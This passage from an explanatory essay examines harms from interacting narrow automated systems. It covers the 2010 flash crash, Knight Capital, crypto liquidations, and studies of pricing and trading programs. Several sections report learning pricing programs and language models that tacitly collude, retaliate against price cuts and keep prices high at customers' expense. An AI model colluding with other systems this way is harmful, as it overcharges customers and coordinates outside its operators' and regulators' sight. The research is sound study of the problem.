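Christiano's toaster comparison has the same gap. A car engine does not steer the climate towards warmth either, but the emissions of many cars add up. If a news feed makes its users slightly more hostile to one another, the total harm grows with the number of users, even if the feed never learns to do anything else. The comparison gives good reason to doubt that a feed will take control of society, but less reason to doubt that it could do serious damage.

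Part of the dispute is about what counts as severe. Ngo was asking about humanity's long-term future, so only extreme harms would qualify. He accepted that narrow AI could make social media far more addictive, perhaps even as addictive as heroin. But many people avoid heroin because they know what it does, so he expected a large public health problem rather than a catastrophe. He also took emotional manipulation seriously, because people supply endless data about what moves them and human psychology changes too slowly for that data to go out of date. Someone can therefore agree with Ngo about extinction and still expect narrow systems to harm many millions of people.

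A world without general AI agents would still contain people, who can plan, resist correction and coordinate. Ngo worried that a small elite could use AI to hold power indefinitely, and that the elite could be smaller if it handed more of the work of control to AI. Narrow surveillance and propaganda tools might do much of that work, while people supplied the strategy. This is misuse rather than an interaction failure, but it means a ban on general agents would not remove every danger that depends on planning.

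Harm that no person plans either is a harder case. Ngo considered whether a single AI system might come to run an electricity grid or the internet and then fail, and he expected normal precautions to deal with this. One reader was less confident and cited the 2010 flash crash in American share prices as evidence of fragility. Another imagined a slow decline in which people and narrow AI keep adding rules and features to institutions until nobody understands them. People would then depend on the AI to run those institutions and would be less able to reverse course if things got worse. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who took part in the 2019 discussion, thought that the damage from measurable targets was already well under way and had begun before machine learning. If so, machine learning has worsened a problem that started without general agents.

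General agents are already in wide use, so nobody can now test these claims by observing a world that has only narrow systems. The evidence has to come from cases in which simple programs acted largely by themselves, many of which predate general agents. New cases will be harder to interpret. When a general agent chooses the targets for a thousand pricing programs, or finds and repairs a fault in how they interact, investigators will have trouble deciding how much of the result to attribute to the programs.

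## Whether ordinary trading programs can crash a market together

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell about 1,000 points, most of it in under five minutes. It regained most of the loss within half an hour. No news appeared that could explain the fall or the recovery. Programs did much of the trading, and the exchanges recorded it down to fractions of a second, so the "flash crash" is unusually good evidence of how simple programs can affect one another.

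The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated the crash. Their staff's final report of 30 September 2010, summarised in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), traces the crash to one large automated sale in a nervous market and to how other traders and their programs responded. The CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". Others have since pointed to broken links between markets and to a manipulator in London.

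### E-Minis, market makers and liquidity

The sale took place in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that day. A fund that owns shares and fears a fall can sell E-Minis, so that a gain on the contracts offsets the loss on the shares. E-Minis trade only on CME Group's electronic exchange in Chicago, while the shares themselves trade on many exchanges and private venues. New information usually moves the E-Mini's price before it moves share prices.

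Buyers and sellers seldom arrive at the same moment, so market makers keep offers open to both, for example to buy at 1,100.00 and sell at 1,100.25, and earn the difference. The price may fall while they hold what they have bought, so they limit how much they hold. No rule required anyone to act as a market maker in the E-Mini.

Liquidity is the ease of trading a large amount without moving the price much. One measure is depth, the total of the offers waiting in the market. Suppose buyers are waiting to take 500 contracts at the best price and another 500 at each quarter-point below it. Selling 5,000 contracts at once then uses up ten price levels and pushes the price down 2.5 points. If buyers are waiting to take only 50 contracts at each level, the same sale pushes the price down 25 points.

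A market can have very high volume but little liquidity, because volume counts how many contracts change hands, even when hardly anyone is willing to keep them.

### From 2:32 to 3:08

Worries about Greek government debt had already unsettled the market. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, the Dow was down about 2.5%, and outstanding buy orders for the E-Mini had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later, a mutual fund group, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge its shares.

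The group used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The group had made a sale of this size before, using a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price, time and volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with about 20 minutes this time.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. Fast traders, long-term investors and dealers who trade across markets buy the contracts |
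| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fast traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. The E-Mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders mostly trade with one another. The price falls a further 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's automatic safeguard stops E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the E-Mini soon starts to recover, but many individual shares keep falling |
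| 2:51 | The program finishes its sale |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back at sensible prices |
| 3:08 | The E-Mini is close to its level before the plunge |

The fast traders were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often and hold each position only briefly. In the 15 seconds before the pause, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The staff called this a "hot-potato" effect. Over the same seconds, outstanding offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

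### How more trading led to faster selling

The program's rule fits on one line. If V is the number of contracts that everyone trades in a minute, and S is the number the program sells, then

S(this minute) = 0.09 × V(previous minute).

A rule like this normally makes sense because a busy market can usually absorb more selling, so volume serves as a proxy for liquidity. On 6 May conditions were so unusual that volume no longer indicated liquidity, as in "extremal" Goodhart. The program's own sales also raised the volume it was using as a guide. When it sold a contract to a fast trader, who sold it to a second, who sold it to a third, volume rose by three although no lasting buyer had appeared.

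Suppose other people trade 20,000 contracts a minute whatever happens, and each contract the program sells changes hands ten times before someone keeps it.

| Minute | Volume in the previous minute | Program sells | Total volume this minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 1,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 38,000 | 3,420 | 54,200 |
| 3 | 54,200 | 4,878 | 68,780 |

If each contract changed hands only once, the program would sell about 1,977 contracts in the third minute, less than half as many. This follows the cascade model, with R equal to 0.09 times the number of trades per contract. At ten trades, R is 0.9 and the volume would eventually level off at 200,000 contracts a minute. Above about eleven trades, R exceeds 1 and only the size of the order would limit the acceleration.

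The real sale did speed up. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45, or 2,700 a minute, and the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes, or 6,700 a minute. But it sold fastest after the price had reached its lowest point, and the price rose anyway. The loop between volume and selling was real, but it cannot explain the whole crash. The number of people willing to buy mattered as much.

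### Shares for a penny

Arbitrage spread the fall from Chicago to the stock market. Arbitrageurs buy something where it is cheap and sell its equivalent where it is more expensive. As the E-Mini fell, they bought it and sold either the underlying shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund that follows the S&P 500 and trades like a share. This kept prices in the two markets close together, as it does every day, but it also spread the shortage of buyers from one to the other. Between 2:41 and 2:45:27, the E-Mini fell by more than 5% and SPY by more than 6%.

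A second crisis then began in individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sudden price move so that staff could consider whether the prices were errors, how much more the firm could afford to lose, and whether exchanges would later cancel the trades. Some staff feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms reduced their offers, and a significant number withdrew completely. Dealers usually fill small investors' orders themselves, but they now sent them to the public exchanges, where buyers were already scarce.

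Other automatic instructions kept selling. A stop-loss order tells a broker to sell once a share drops to a chosen price, usually at whatever price the market then offers. With the real buyers gone, some of these orders were matched with "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices that market makers post only because a rule requires them to always quote a price. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) cites a source reporting that Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Someone also paid almost $100,000 for a share of Apple.

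Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges cancelled all of these trades after the market closed. About 70% of the securities affected were exchange-traded funds, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Such extreme prices were exceptional, since over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

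The firms' pauses are the clearest interaction failure of the afternoon. A single firm is wise to stop trading when its program meets prices it was not built for, and its absence would barely affect the market. When many firms stop at once, the remaining sellers have nobody to sell to. Testing each firm's safeguard separately would not have revealed this problem, because each one worked as intended.

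The exchange's own safeguard, by contrast, stopped buyers and sellers together. It acts when the next trade would set off a chain of stop-loss orders and move the E-Mini by more than six points. For five seconds, traders could add, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place. The exchange then reopened with an auction. The safeguard had also operated several times during the financial crisis of autumn 2008. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in volatile shares, but the other exchanges carried on. Some people told investigators that the slowdown merely sent sellers to places with even fewer buyers, while others thought it had helped by attracting new buyers.

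### Whether the fast traders caused it

Many people blamed high-frequency traders. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues checked this in *The Flash Crash*, using confidential CFTC records that identify the account on each side of every E-Mini trade. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how much each traded and held. Among the accounts that traded constantly and held little, they labelled the 16 most active "High Frequency Traders". These 16 made up about 34% of all trading on the three days before the crash and about 29% on 6 May, the day of the crash.

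The group never held more than about 4,000 contracts in total, on the day of the crash or before it, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Together they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 contracts for more than a moment, however they behaved. Most of the surplus went to traders who could hold more, probably because they were selling shares against it, and who would buy only as the price fell.

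Kirilenko and colleagues then measured how the fast traders' holdings changed from second to second as prices moved, and tested whether this relationship changed during the plunge. They found no significant change, which rules out the explanation that the fast traders suddenly panicked or attacked the market. The slower market makers did behave differently during the plunge.

The programs could still have done harm on 6 May, even though they behaved much as usual. On the three ordinary days, their accounts made about 34% of the sales in which a seller accepted a waiting offer to buy. Their share rose to 55% just before the highest price offered by buyers dropped, and was 15% just after. They were quick to take the last good offers before slower traders could withdraw them, and they did much the same on 6 May. Kirilenko and colleagues make no claim about cause, because prices and holdings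 affect each other. Their finding fits an interaction failure well, since the programs kept working as usual when market conditions had made that dangerous.

### Whether one order was big enough

The exchange, CME Group (2010), disputed accounts that blamed the mutual fund's order. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume, and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. The fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and it made more than half of its sales during the recovery. CME Group considered the order a legitimate hedge that the fund had placed in small pieces, as is normal practice.

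The 5% figure is weaker evidence against the staff's account than it seems. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, a program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume sells only 4.5% of the current minute's. Fast traders were also passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised total volume and so lowered the fund's share of it. The fund was trying to sell its contracts for good, and there were few buyers who might keep them. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net, while long-term buyers bought about 50,000. The fund's sales of 35,000 contracts exceeded that gap of about 30,000.

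CME Group is right, though, that the order alone cannot have caused the crash. In the previous 12 months, traders had made two other single-day sales of at least this size in the E-Mini, one by the same fund, without a comparable crash. Research that Kirilenko and colleagues cite also found that half of the program's orders were limit orders, which set a minimum price, so the program was not simply selling at any price.

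In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) estimated how far such a sale should move the price, using about 400,000 large orders in individual shares and adjusting for how much faster the index market runs. They calculated that selling 5% of a day's volume in index futures is like selling 5% of a single share's daily volume every day for 225 days. For the order of 6 May, the adjusted model predicts a fall of 0.61%, compared with 0.03% under the conventional method. The actual fall was 5.12%, more than eight times the higher estimate.

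That leaves most of the crash unexplained by the size of the order. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the fragile state of the market and the speed of the sale, which their model ignores, may explain some of the difference. The model is also rough. For the crash of 1929, it predicts a fall of 46%, but prices fell 25%. Its estimate for 2010 makes it unlikely that the order alone was enough, but doesn't show how much of the remaining four and a half percentage points came from the speed of the sale, nervous investors or other traders' programs.

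Aldrich and colleagues mostly agree with the regulators. They examined every order and cancellation in the E-Mini, and in SPY on one of the main exchanges. They also built a simulation in which a large sale in an unsettled market can produce a flash crash without any news. In the simulation, the risk of a crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up liquidity to slower traders who judge what shares are worth. They describe this as one possible explanation that fits the data.

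### Links that broke

In the staff's account, the crash spread because arbitrage tied the markets together. Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen think the trouble started when arbitrage between trading venues broke down. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* offers what they call "suggestive evidence" that this happened before prices crashed. A seller in Chicago could then reach only the buyers in Chicago, so a small part of the country's investors had to absorb a sale that might have been spread across all of them.

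In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen reports that prices for the same share stopped matching across exchanges shortly before the plunge, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. After the breakdown, the E-Mini recovered more slowly than SPY. At the widest point, someone could have bought the E-Mini for over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY, a gap that arbitrageurs would close in normal times. The mutual fund sold most of its contracts in these minutes. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that this cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

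The two accounts may describe different minutes of the crash. Arbitrageurs told the regulators that they were buying E-Minis and selling shares as prices fell, and SPY did fall along with the E-Mini. The links between markets could have transmitted the first part of the fall and then failed under the strain. The order of events affects which remedy would work. Slowing the connections should help if tight coupling did the damage, as in the normal accidents Perrow described, but slowing one market could make things worse if the damage came from markets losing contact.

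The claim that every part worked as designed would also be wrong if one part was faulty, and Aldrich and colleagues found a possible fault in the public record of trades. As the crash began, reports of SPY trades started to arrive late, so the feed carried increasingly old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to mark the reports as late, and the recovery started immediately. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices and returned when they knew which ones to ignore. Alternatively, the rush of trading may have caused the delays. The exchange's five-second pause happened at nearly the same time, so the timing alone is not enough to tell whether the pause or the marking brought buyers back. The regulators' staff did not think that delays in market data were the main cause of the crash.

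### The manipulator

Nearly five years after the crash, the American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to it. Fox Business' *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest* reported that his arrest had led CME Group to say it might review its position on the crash. Sarao had been "spoofing", or placing orders that he meant to cancel. He filled the E-Mini's order book with large offers to sell at prices somewhat above the market, where nobody would accept them. Other traders might conclude that heavy selling was coming and lower their own prices. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

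Sarao's guilty plea to spoofing does not establish that his spoofing caused the crash. The government's experts argued that large imbalances between offers to buy and sell affect later prices even when the offers are far from the current price. Aldrich and colleagues tested this with the complete order book. They confirmed that offers to sell had piled up in the hour before the crash, in a pattern consistent with Sarao's methods. But on the days they studied, imbalances that far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices. They judged it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash, though they could not rule out that some program was monitoring those distant offers and withdrew from the market because of them.

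Sarao's case shows that not everyone in the market behaved properly that day, but it does less to undermine the claim that no one caused the crash on purpose. He wanted small movements he could profit from, and Aldrich and colleagues argue that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen a collapse. If his orders did contribute to the crash, they did so because other traders and programs reacted to them. If one man could bring down the market by misleading other people's software, the market was, if anything, more fragile than the regulators described.

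The mutual fund carries a different sort of responsibility. It broke no rule, and a CFTC official called its timing "unfortunate". But it had sold the same amount more carefully before, and someone chose the cruder setting on a day when the market was visibly under stress. The fund could have set a minimum price or a minimum time for the sale with little downside.

### Knight Capital and the crypto liquidations

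A trading program can also do great damage on its own. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest dealers in American shares, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to an SEC order published the following year, a technician had missed one of the eight servers on which Knight was installing new software. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on a function Knight had not used for years but had never deleted. On the missed server, the signal switched that function on again, and it kept sending orders because it no longer registered when it had bought or sold enough. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

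Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that worked, which started the old function there too. Outside investors rescued Knight within days, and it merged with a rival the next year.

This was an ordinary component failure. Checking the eighth server would have revealed it, and deleting the old function would have prevented it. Knight, which made the mistake, bore most of the loss. Other traders' programs mattered only because they took the other side of Knight's bad trades. This event is easy to confuse with the 2010 crash because both involved fast programs and senseless orders, but better testing within one firm would have prevented only Knight's failure.

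The cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025 was more like the 2010 flash crash. It began when President Trump threatened to put an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Many traders had borrowed heavily to bet on rising prices. Someone who puts down $10,000 to control $100,000 worth of bitcoin loses the whole stake if the price falls 10%, so the exchange's program closes the position shortly before that point to protect the lender. It does this by selling, which pushes the price down towards the level at which it closes the next trader's position.

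Within 24 hours, exchanges had closed more than $19 billion of such positions, belonging to about 1.6 million traders, according to the data firm CoinGlass. The traders lost less than that, because much of the $19 billion was borrowed. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to about $105,000, and many smaller currencies fell much further.

Two details recall the disputes over 2010. When forced sales could not cover the losses, some exchanges automatically closed winning bets on the other side. This protected the exchanges, but some of those bets were hedges, and the market makers who lost them had good reason to stop trading. Binance, the largest exchange, valued some of its customers' collateral by the price on its own market. USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents there while it traded close to a dollar elsewhere. Customers who had pledged it lost their positions because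 of a local price, much as the mutual fund in 2010 had sold into a local shortage of buyers. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation.

Each liquidation rule did what its exchange had written it to do, so the cascade can be explained without a fault in any one program. Real news started the fall, and people had chosen to take on the very large debts that the rules acted on, but the programs made the fall far worse. Unlike the American exchanges in 2010, the crypto exchanges mostly let the trades stand, so a trader whose position had closed at the bottom gained nothing when prices rose again.

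### How far the evidence from 2010 reaches

The 2010 crash did not require a general agent. The selling program, the stop-loss orders, the firms' pauses and the stub quotes could each be described in one sentence. The fast traders' programs were more sophisticated, but Kirilenko and colleagues could describe their behavior without assuming that they planned more than a few seconds ahead. The crash is strong evidence that narrow programs can cause a sudden failure across a large market, and it makes the electricity price bubble that Darius and colleagues imagine much more plausible.

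The crash is weaker evidence about optimization, because the fund's program followed a fixed percentage and did not optimize anything. A program that minimized the cost of the sale might have slowed down, since by Menkveld and Yueshen's estimate haste cost the fund at least $98.6 million. Better optimizers would have prevented some of the harm, at least where the program's owner also bore the losses from its mistakes. This may not hold for the firms that switched off their systems, because withdrawing was probably the best choice for each of them, and smarter programs might only have withdrawn sooner.

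People can also cause flash crashes without automation. Three days after the stock market crash of October 1987, large sell orders at the opening, which the press attributed to the investor George Soros, sent index futures down 22%. They recovered within minutes. Kyle and Obizhaeva's model predicts a fall of only 6% for those orders, so that crash, too, was much larger than the size of the sale would explain. In 2010, automation seems to have let the trouble spread from one futures contract to hundreds of shares and funds within about a quarter of an hour, faster than the staff of trading firms could work out whether the prices were real.

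The damage was mostly reversible. Hundreds of billions of dollars of market value disappeared and came back the same afternoon. But the exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60% away from the earlier price, so an investor whose stop-loss order had sold at half the earlier price lost the money. Regulators started testing pauses for individual shares within weeks. The market also had advantages that few other systems share. One exchange could stop all E-Mini trading at once, and a price of one cent for Accenture was so obviously wrong that nobody had to argue about it.

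The remaining dispute is about how much each cause contributed, which the available data cannot resolve. Kirilenko and colleagues could see who made each trade, but their data left out orders that never traded, which include nearly everything Sarao did. Aldrich and colleagues had every E-Mini order without knowing who placed it. Combining the two kinds of data would show which accounts withdrew first, whether they did so after the distant selling offers appeared, and whether arbitrageurs had already stopped trading by then.

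Even that would not show what would have happened without the mutual fund's order or without Sarao, because the other programs would have reacted differently. To find out, investigators would have to rerun the programs in a simulated market, changing one thing at a time: setting a minimum price for the fund's sale, removing the spoofing, or fixing the link between Chicago and New York. Nobody outside the trading firms has had the programs' specifications. If the fall shrank to about half a percent once the sale had a price limit, the regulators' account would be essentially right. If the fall hardly changed, the danger lay in the state of the market, and some other order would probably have triggered the crash.

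## Whether separate learning systems settle into joint harm

The selling program in the 2010 flash crash followed a fixed rule, and the worst was over within the hour. Many newer pricing programs adjust their behaviour based on what earns money. The programs at two neighbouring petrol stations might each learn, without any instruction, that cutting prices is unprofitable, and drivers could then overpay for years without noticing anything odd. Economists call this tacit collusion if the rivals keep prices above the competitive level without ever communicating, by responding to price cuts in a way that makes the cuts unprofitable.

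### How a program learns to price

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated market in which two pricing programs competed. Both used Q-learning, a simple way of learning by trial and error. Each program kept a table with a row for each situation it could face and a column for each price it could charge. Each cell held an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. In the main experiment there were 15 possible prices, and a situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so each table had 225 rows (15 × 15) and 3,375 cells (225 × 15).

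After each period, the program updates only the cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets, and δ sets how much the program values future profit. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old estimate for a price is 6.00. Charging that price earns 0.30 and leads to a situation whose best estimate is 6.20. The new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.03. Because the formula includes the value of the situation that follows, the program can learn that a price cut raises profit now but lowers it later.

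Each program sometimes picks a price at random, because it would learn little about other prices if it always chose the one with the highest estimate. The chance of a random choice after t periods is e^(−βt). In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, β is 0.000004, so about two-thirds of choices are still random after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million.

The two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If each firm simply chose its best price given the other's, both would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that controlled both products would roughly double that margin. Calvano and colleagues measured how far the programs moved from competition towards monopoly with a "profit gain":

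Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If a firm would earn 100 under competition and 150 under monopoly, a profit gain of 85% means that it earns 142.50. The programs reached about that level, and across 10,000 combinations of α and β the gain stayed between 70% and 90%. Changes to the market or the programs lowered it by varying amounts:

| Set-up | Profit gain |
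|---|---|
| Two identical firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm's costs are a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| Demand varies at random | 70–80% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
| Programs give future profit little weight (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

The last row is a control. When programs put little weight on future profits, a rival's later response has little effect on their choices. These programs priced almost competitively, as did programs with no memory of past prices. The high prices elsewhere in the table therefore depend on something the programs had learned about each other's reactions.

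### What happens after a price cut

Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by dropping its price about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the long-run profit of the firm that made it by 3–4% on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both prices fell further than the cut itself before recovering, which would not happen if the programs were merely drifting back to their earlier prices.

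A table of 3,375 numbers is enough to produce retaliation, although nothing in it represents an agreement or even a rival. Here a few identical programs repeatedly make the same visible decision, as shops and petrol stations do, so the result doesn't refute Drexler's argument that collusion is fragile.

### Slow learners in an artificial market

With intermediate settings, the pricing programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares such figures with a market in which prices change about once an hour, where a million periods would take 114 years.

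Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms could train their programs in simulation first. But such training transfers poorly. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. The gain recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but that could still take years if the programs set one price an hour.

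The objection is weaker for algorithms that learn faster. *Convergence to collusion* tested more advanced algorithms in the same simulated market and found that in some runs they learned collusive prices much sooner. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices, which quickly rose above the competitive level. Because these models are general-purpose, their speed is weaker evidence about narrow pricing software.

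Another objection is that the programs may not be colluding. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether the high prices come from coordination or from the way the programs explore. A Q-learning program might try a low price a few times while its rival is charging even less. It records the low price as a bad choice and, as random experiments become rare, may never check again. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites research in which programs ended up competing when they also estimated what untried prices would have earned. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports a proof that such updating prevents collusion, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites simulations in which enough random exploration also prevents it.

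Poor exploration alone would not explain the price wars that Calvano and colleagues observed. But prices can also stay high without any retaliation. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) discusses programs that store too little information to punish rivals but still reach high prices when they explore too little. *Learning to Charge More* proves that firms using Q-learning have a positive probability of reaching high prices and keeping them forever, without communicating or sharing data. It warns that an investigator who looks only for punishment would miss this.

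Customers pay the same high price whether a firm's pricing program learned badly or would retaliate against price cuts, a point that *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) takes from other researchers. But the cause affects how long the harm lasts. If the program learned badly, a rival with a better one can undercut the firm and take its customers. But better learning doesn't help the rival if the firm's program would retaliate, because retaliation makes cutting the price unprofitable.

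The simulated market is also simpler than a real one. *Online Optimization Algorithms* finds no evidence that Q-learning is particularly common in commercial pricing, and most experiments give every firm the same algorithm. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes an experiment with mixed algorithms in which a newer program based on a neural network exploited the ordinary Q-learner instead of colluding with it. When every firm used the newer program, profits fell quickly as firms joined the market but were still slightly above the competitive level with ten firms.

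Firms also have to choose to use such programs. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) reports only limited evidence that a pricing algorithm favoured collusion in an experiment where people chose whether to adopt it. Simulations can show that separate learners sometimes keep prices high, but measuring the size of the effect in real markets requires market data.

### German petrol stations

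German petrol stations must report their prices to a public database, which both researchers and rivals' software can track. Pricing software that learns from sales and competitors' prices became widely available in Germany in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the data to study what happened to margins, the difference between what a station charges and what it pays for fuel.

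No list existed of the stations that had bought the software, so they inferred it from behaviour. For each station, they looked for sudden changes in four measures:

- how many times a day it changed its price
- how fast it responded to a competitor
- how strongly its price followed crude oil
- how strongly its price followed the local weather

A station counted as an adopter if its largest breaks in at least two of these measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

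Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect profit. For example, a manager might buy it because they expect a good year. To address this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a stand-in for encouragement from the brand's headquarters, which should depend less on conditions at any one station. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarize the accepted study in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* and report that, by this method, adoption raised margins by about 15% overall.

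The comparison between markets is more revealing, because margins rose only at stations that had competitors. If the software simply predicted demand better, it should have helped stations with no local competitor at least as much. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40% compared with markets where none had. Other reports of the estimate differ. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), which summarises a talk by Ershov, gives 30%. The frequently quoted figures of 9% for stations with competitors and 28% for two-station markets, which Hammond and colleagues also use, come from a 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues, including Clark and Ershov.

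If a station used to earn 8 cents a litre, an increase of almost 40% would add about 3 cents, or €1.50 on a 50-litre tank. Few drivers would notice that among the normal changes in fuel prices.

Where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This looks like the retaliation in the simulations, but it could also be a simple policy of matching lower prices. The researchers never saw the software and could not tell whether neighbouring stations had bought it from the same supplier. If so, the supplier's program might have coordinated them directly. Clark and Ershov also stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

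Simple pricing rules can raise prices even when programs neither collude nor learn and every firm competes as hard as it can. Brown and MacKay (2023) show this in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, which studies online retailers that change prices at different speeds. Suppose one shop can change its prices only once a week, while a rival's program undercuts it within the hour. The rival will beat any price the slow shop sets, so the slow shop gains little from a price cut and charges more. The fast shop can then charge more as well and still be cheaper.

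People can also coordinate prices, and the increase in German margins was about as large as other researchers have estimated for coordination among petrol retailers. In Australia, a regular weekly price cycle gave way to a longer one in which a few stations moved first and the rest followed over several days, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*. The economist David Byrne estimates that this change raised margins by roughly 30%. Software may therefore make coordination easier, but there is no sign that it raises margins beyond what people have achieved without it.

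The German results also come from a market that has since changed. DICE's *12 O'Clock Fuel Rule* reports that petrol margins rose by about six cents a litre, twice the increase in the example above, after new fuel rules took effect in April 2026.

### Traders that learn to hold back

Slow learning offers less protection in financial markets because, as Calvano and colleagues note, millions of interactions can take place there within days or even hours. Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated such a market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Several programs have private information about an asset's value, and each uses Q-learning to decide how heavily to trade on it. Buying more of an underpriced asset raises its price faster and leaves less profit for every program, so together they earn the most if they all hold back.

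The programs learned to limit their trading without communicating, in two ways. When there was little random trading by others, a program could infer from the price that somebody had traded too aggressively. It then traded aggressively itself for a while, which wiped out the profit from trading too aggressively. When random trading was heavy, prices no longer revealed who had done what, so the programs could not punish each other this way. They still limited their trading because of a bias in how they learned.

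Suppose an aggressive trade either earns $30 or loses $10, with equal chances, while a cautious one always earns $5. The aggressive trade is better on average, at $10. But if it loses the first few times, the program gives it a low estimate and stops using it, so the estimate stays wrong. If it wins the first few times, the program keeps using it and the estimate falls towards the true $10. The program therefore corrects overestimates of the aggressive trade but not underestimates, which biases it towards caution. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and it works only if the rival programs share the same bias, since a better learner would take the profit that the others leave behind.

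In these simulations, prices reflected less of what informed traders knew and the market became less liquid. Both effects make a market work less well, and low liquidity also contributed to the 2010 flash crash. But the study uses simulated traders with one learning method, so it cannot show how much of this happens on real exchanges.

### Landlords who shared their data

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends apartment rents. The accusation against it was different from anything in the simulations, though critics have often cited it as an example of algorithms that collude. According to the American Justice Department, the software used confidential information supplied by competing landlords, whereas petrol stations post their prices on signs that rivals can see. The department also said that the software had features that limited rent decreases and brought competitors'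 prices into line, and that RealPage hosted meetings at which property managers shared sensitive information. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which competitors coordinate through a common partner without having to talk to each other.

The distinction matters in American law because collusion requires an agreement, so separate programs that learn to keep prices high are generally lawful, as *Learning to Charge More* explains. Shared confidential data gave prosecutors something closer to an agreement. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used the software for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments around Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham, WSOC-TV reports.

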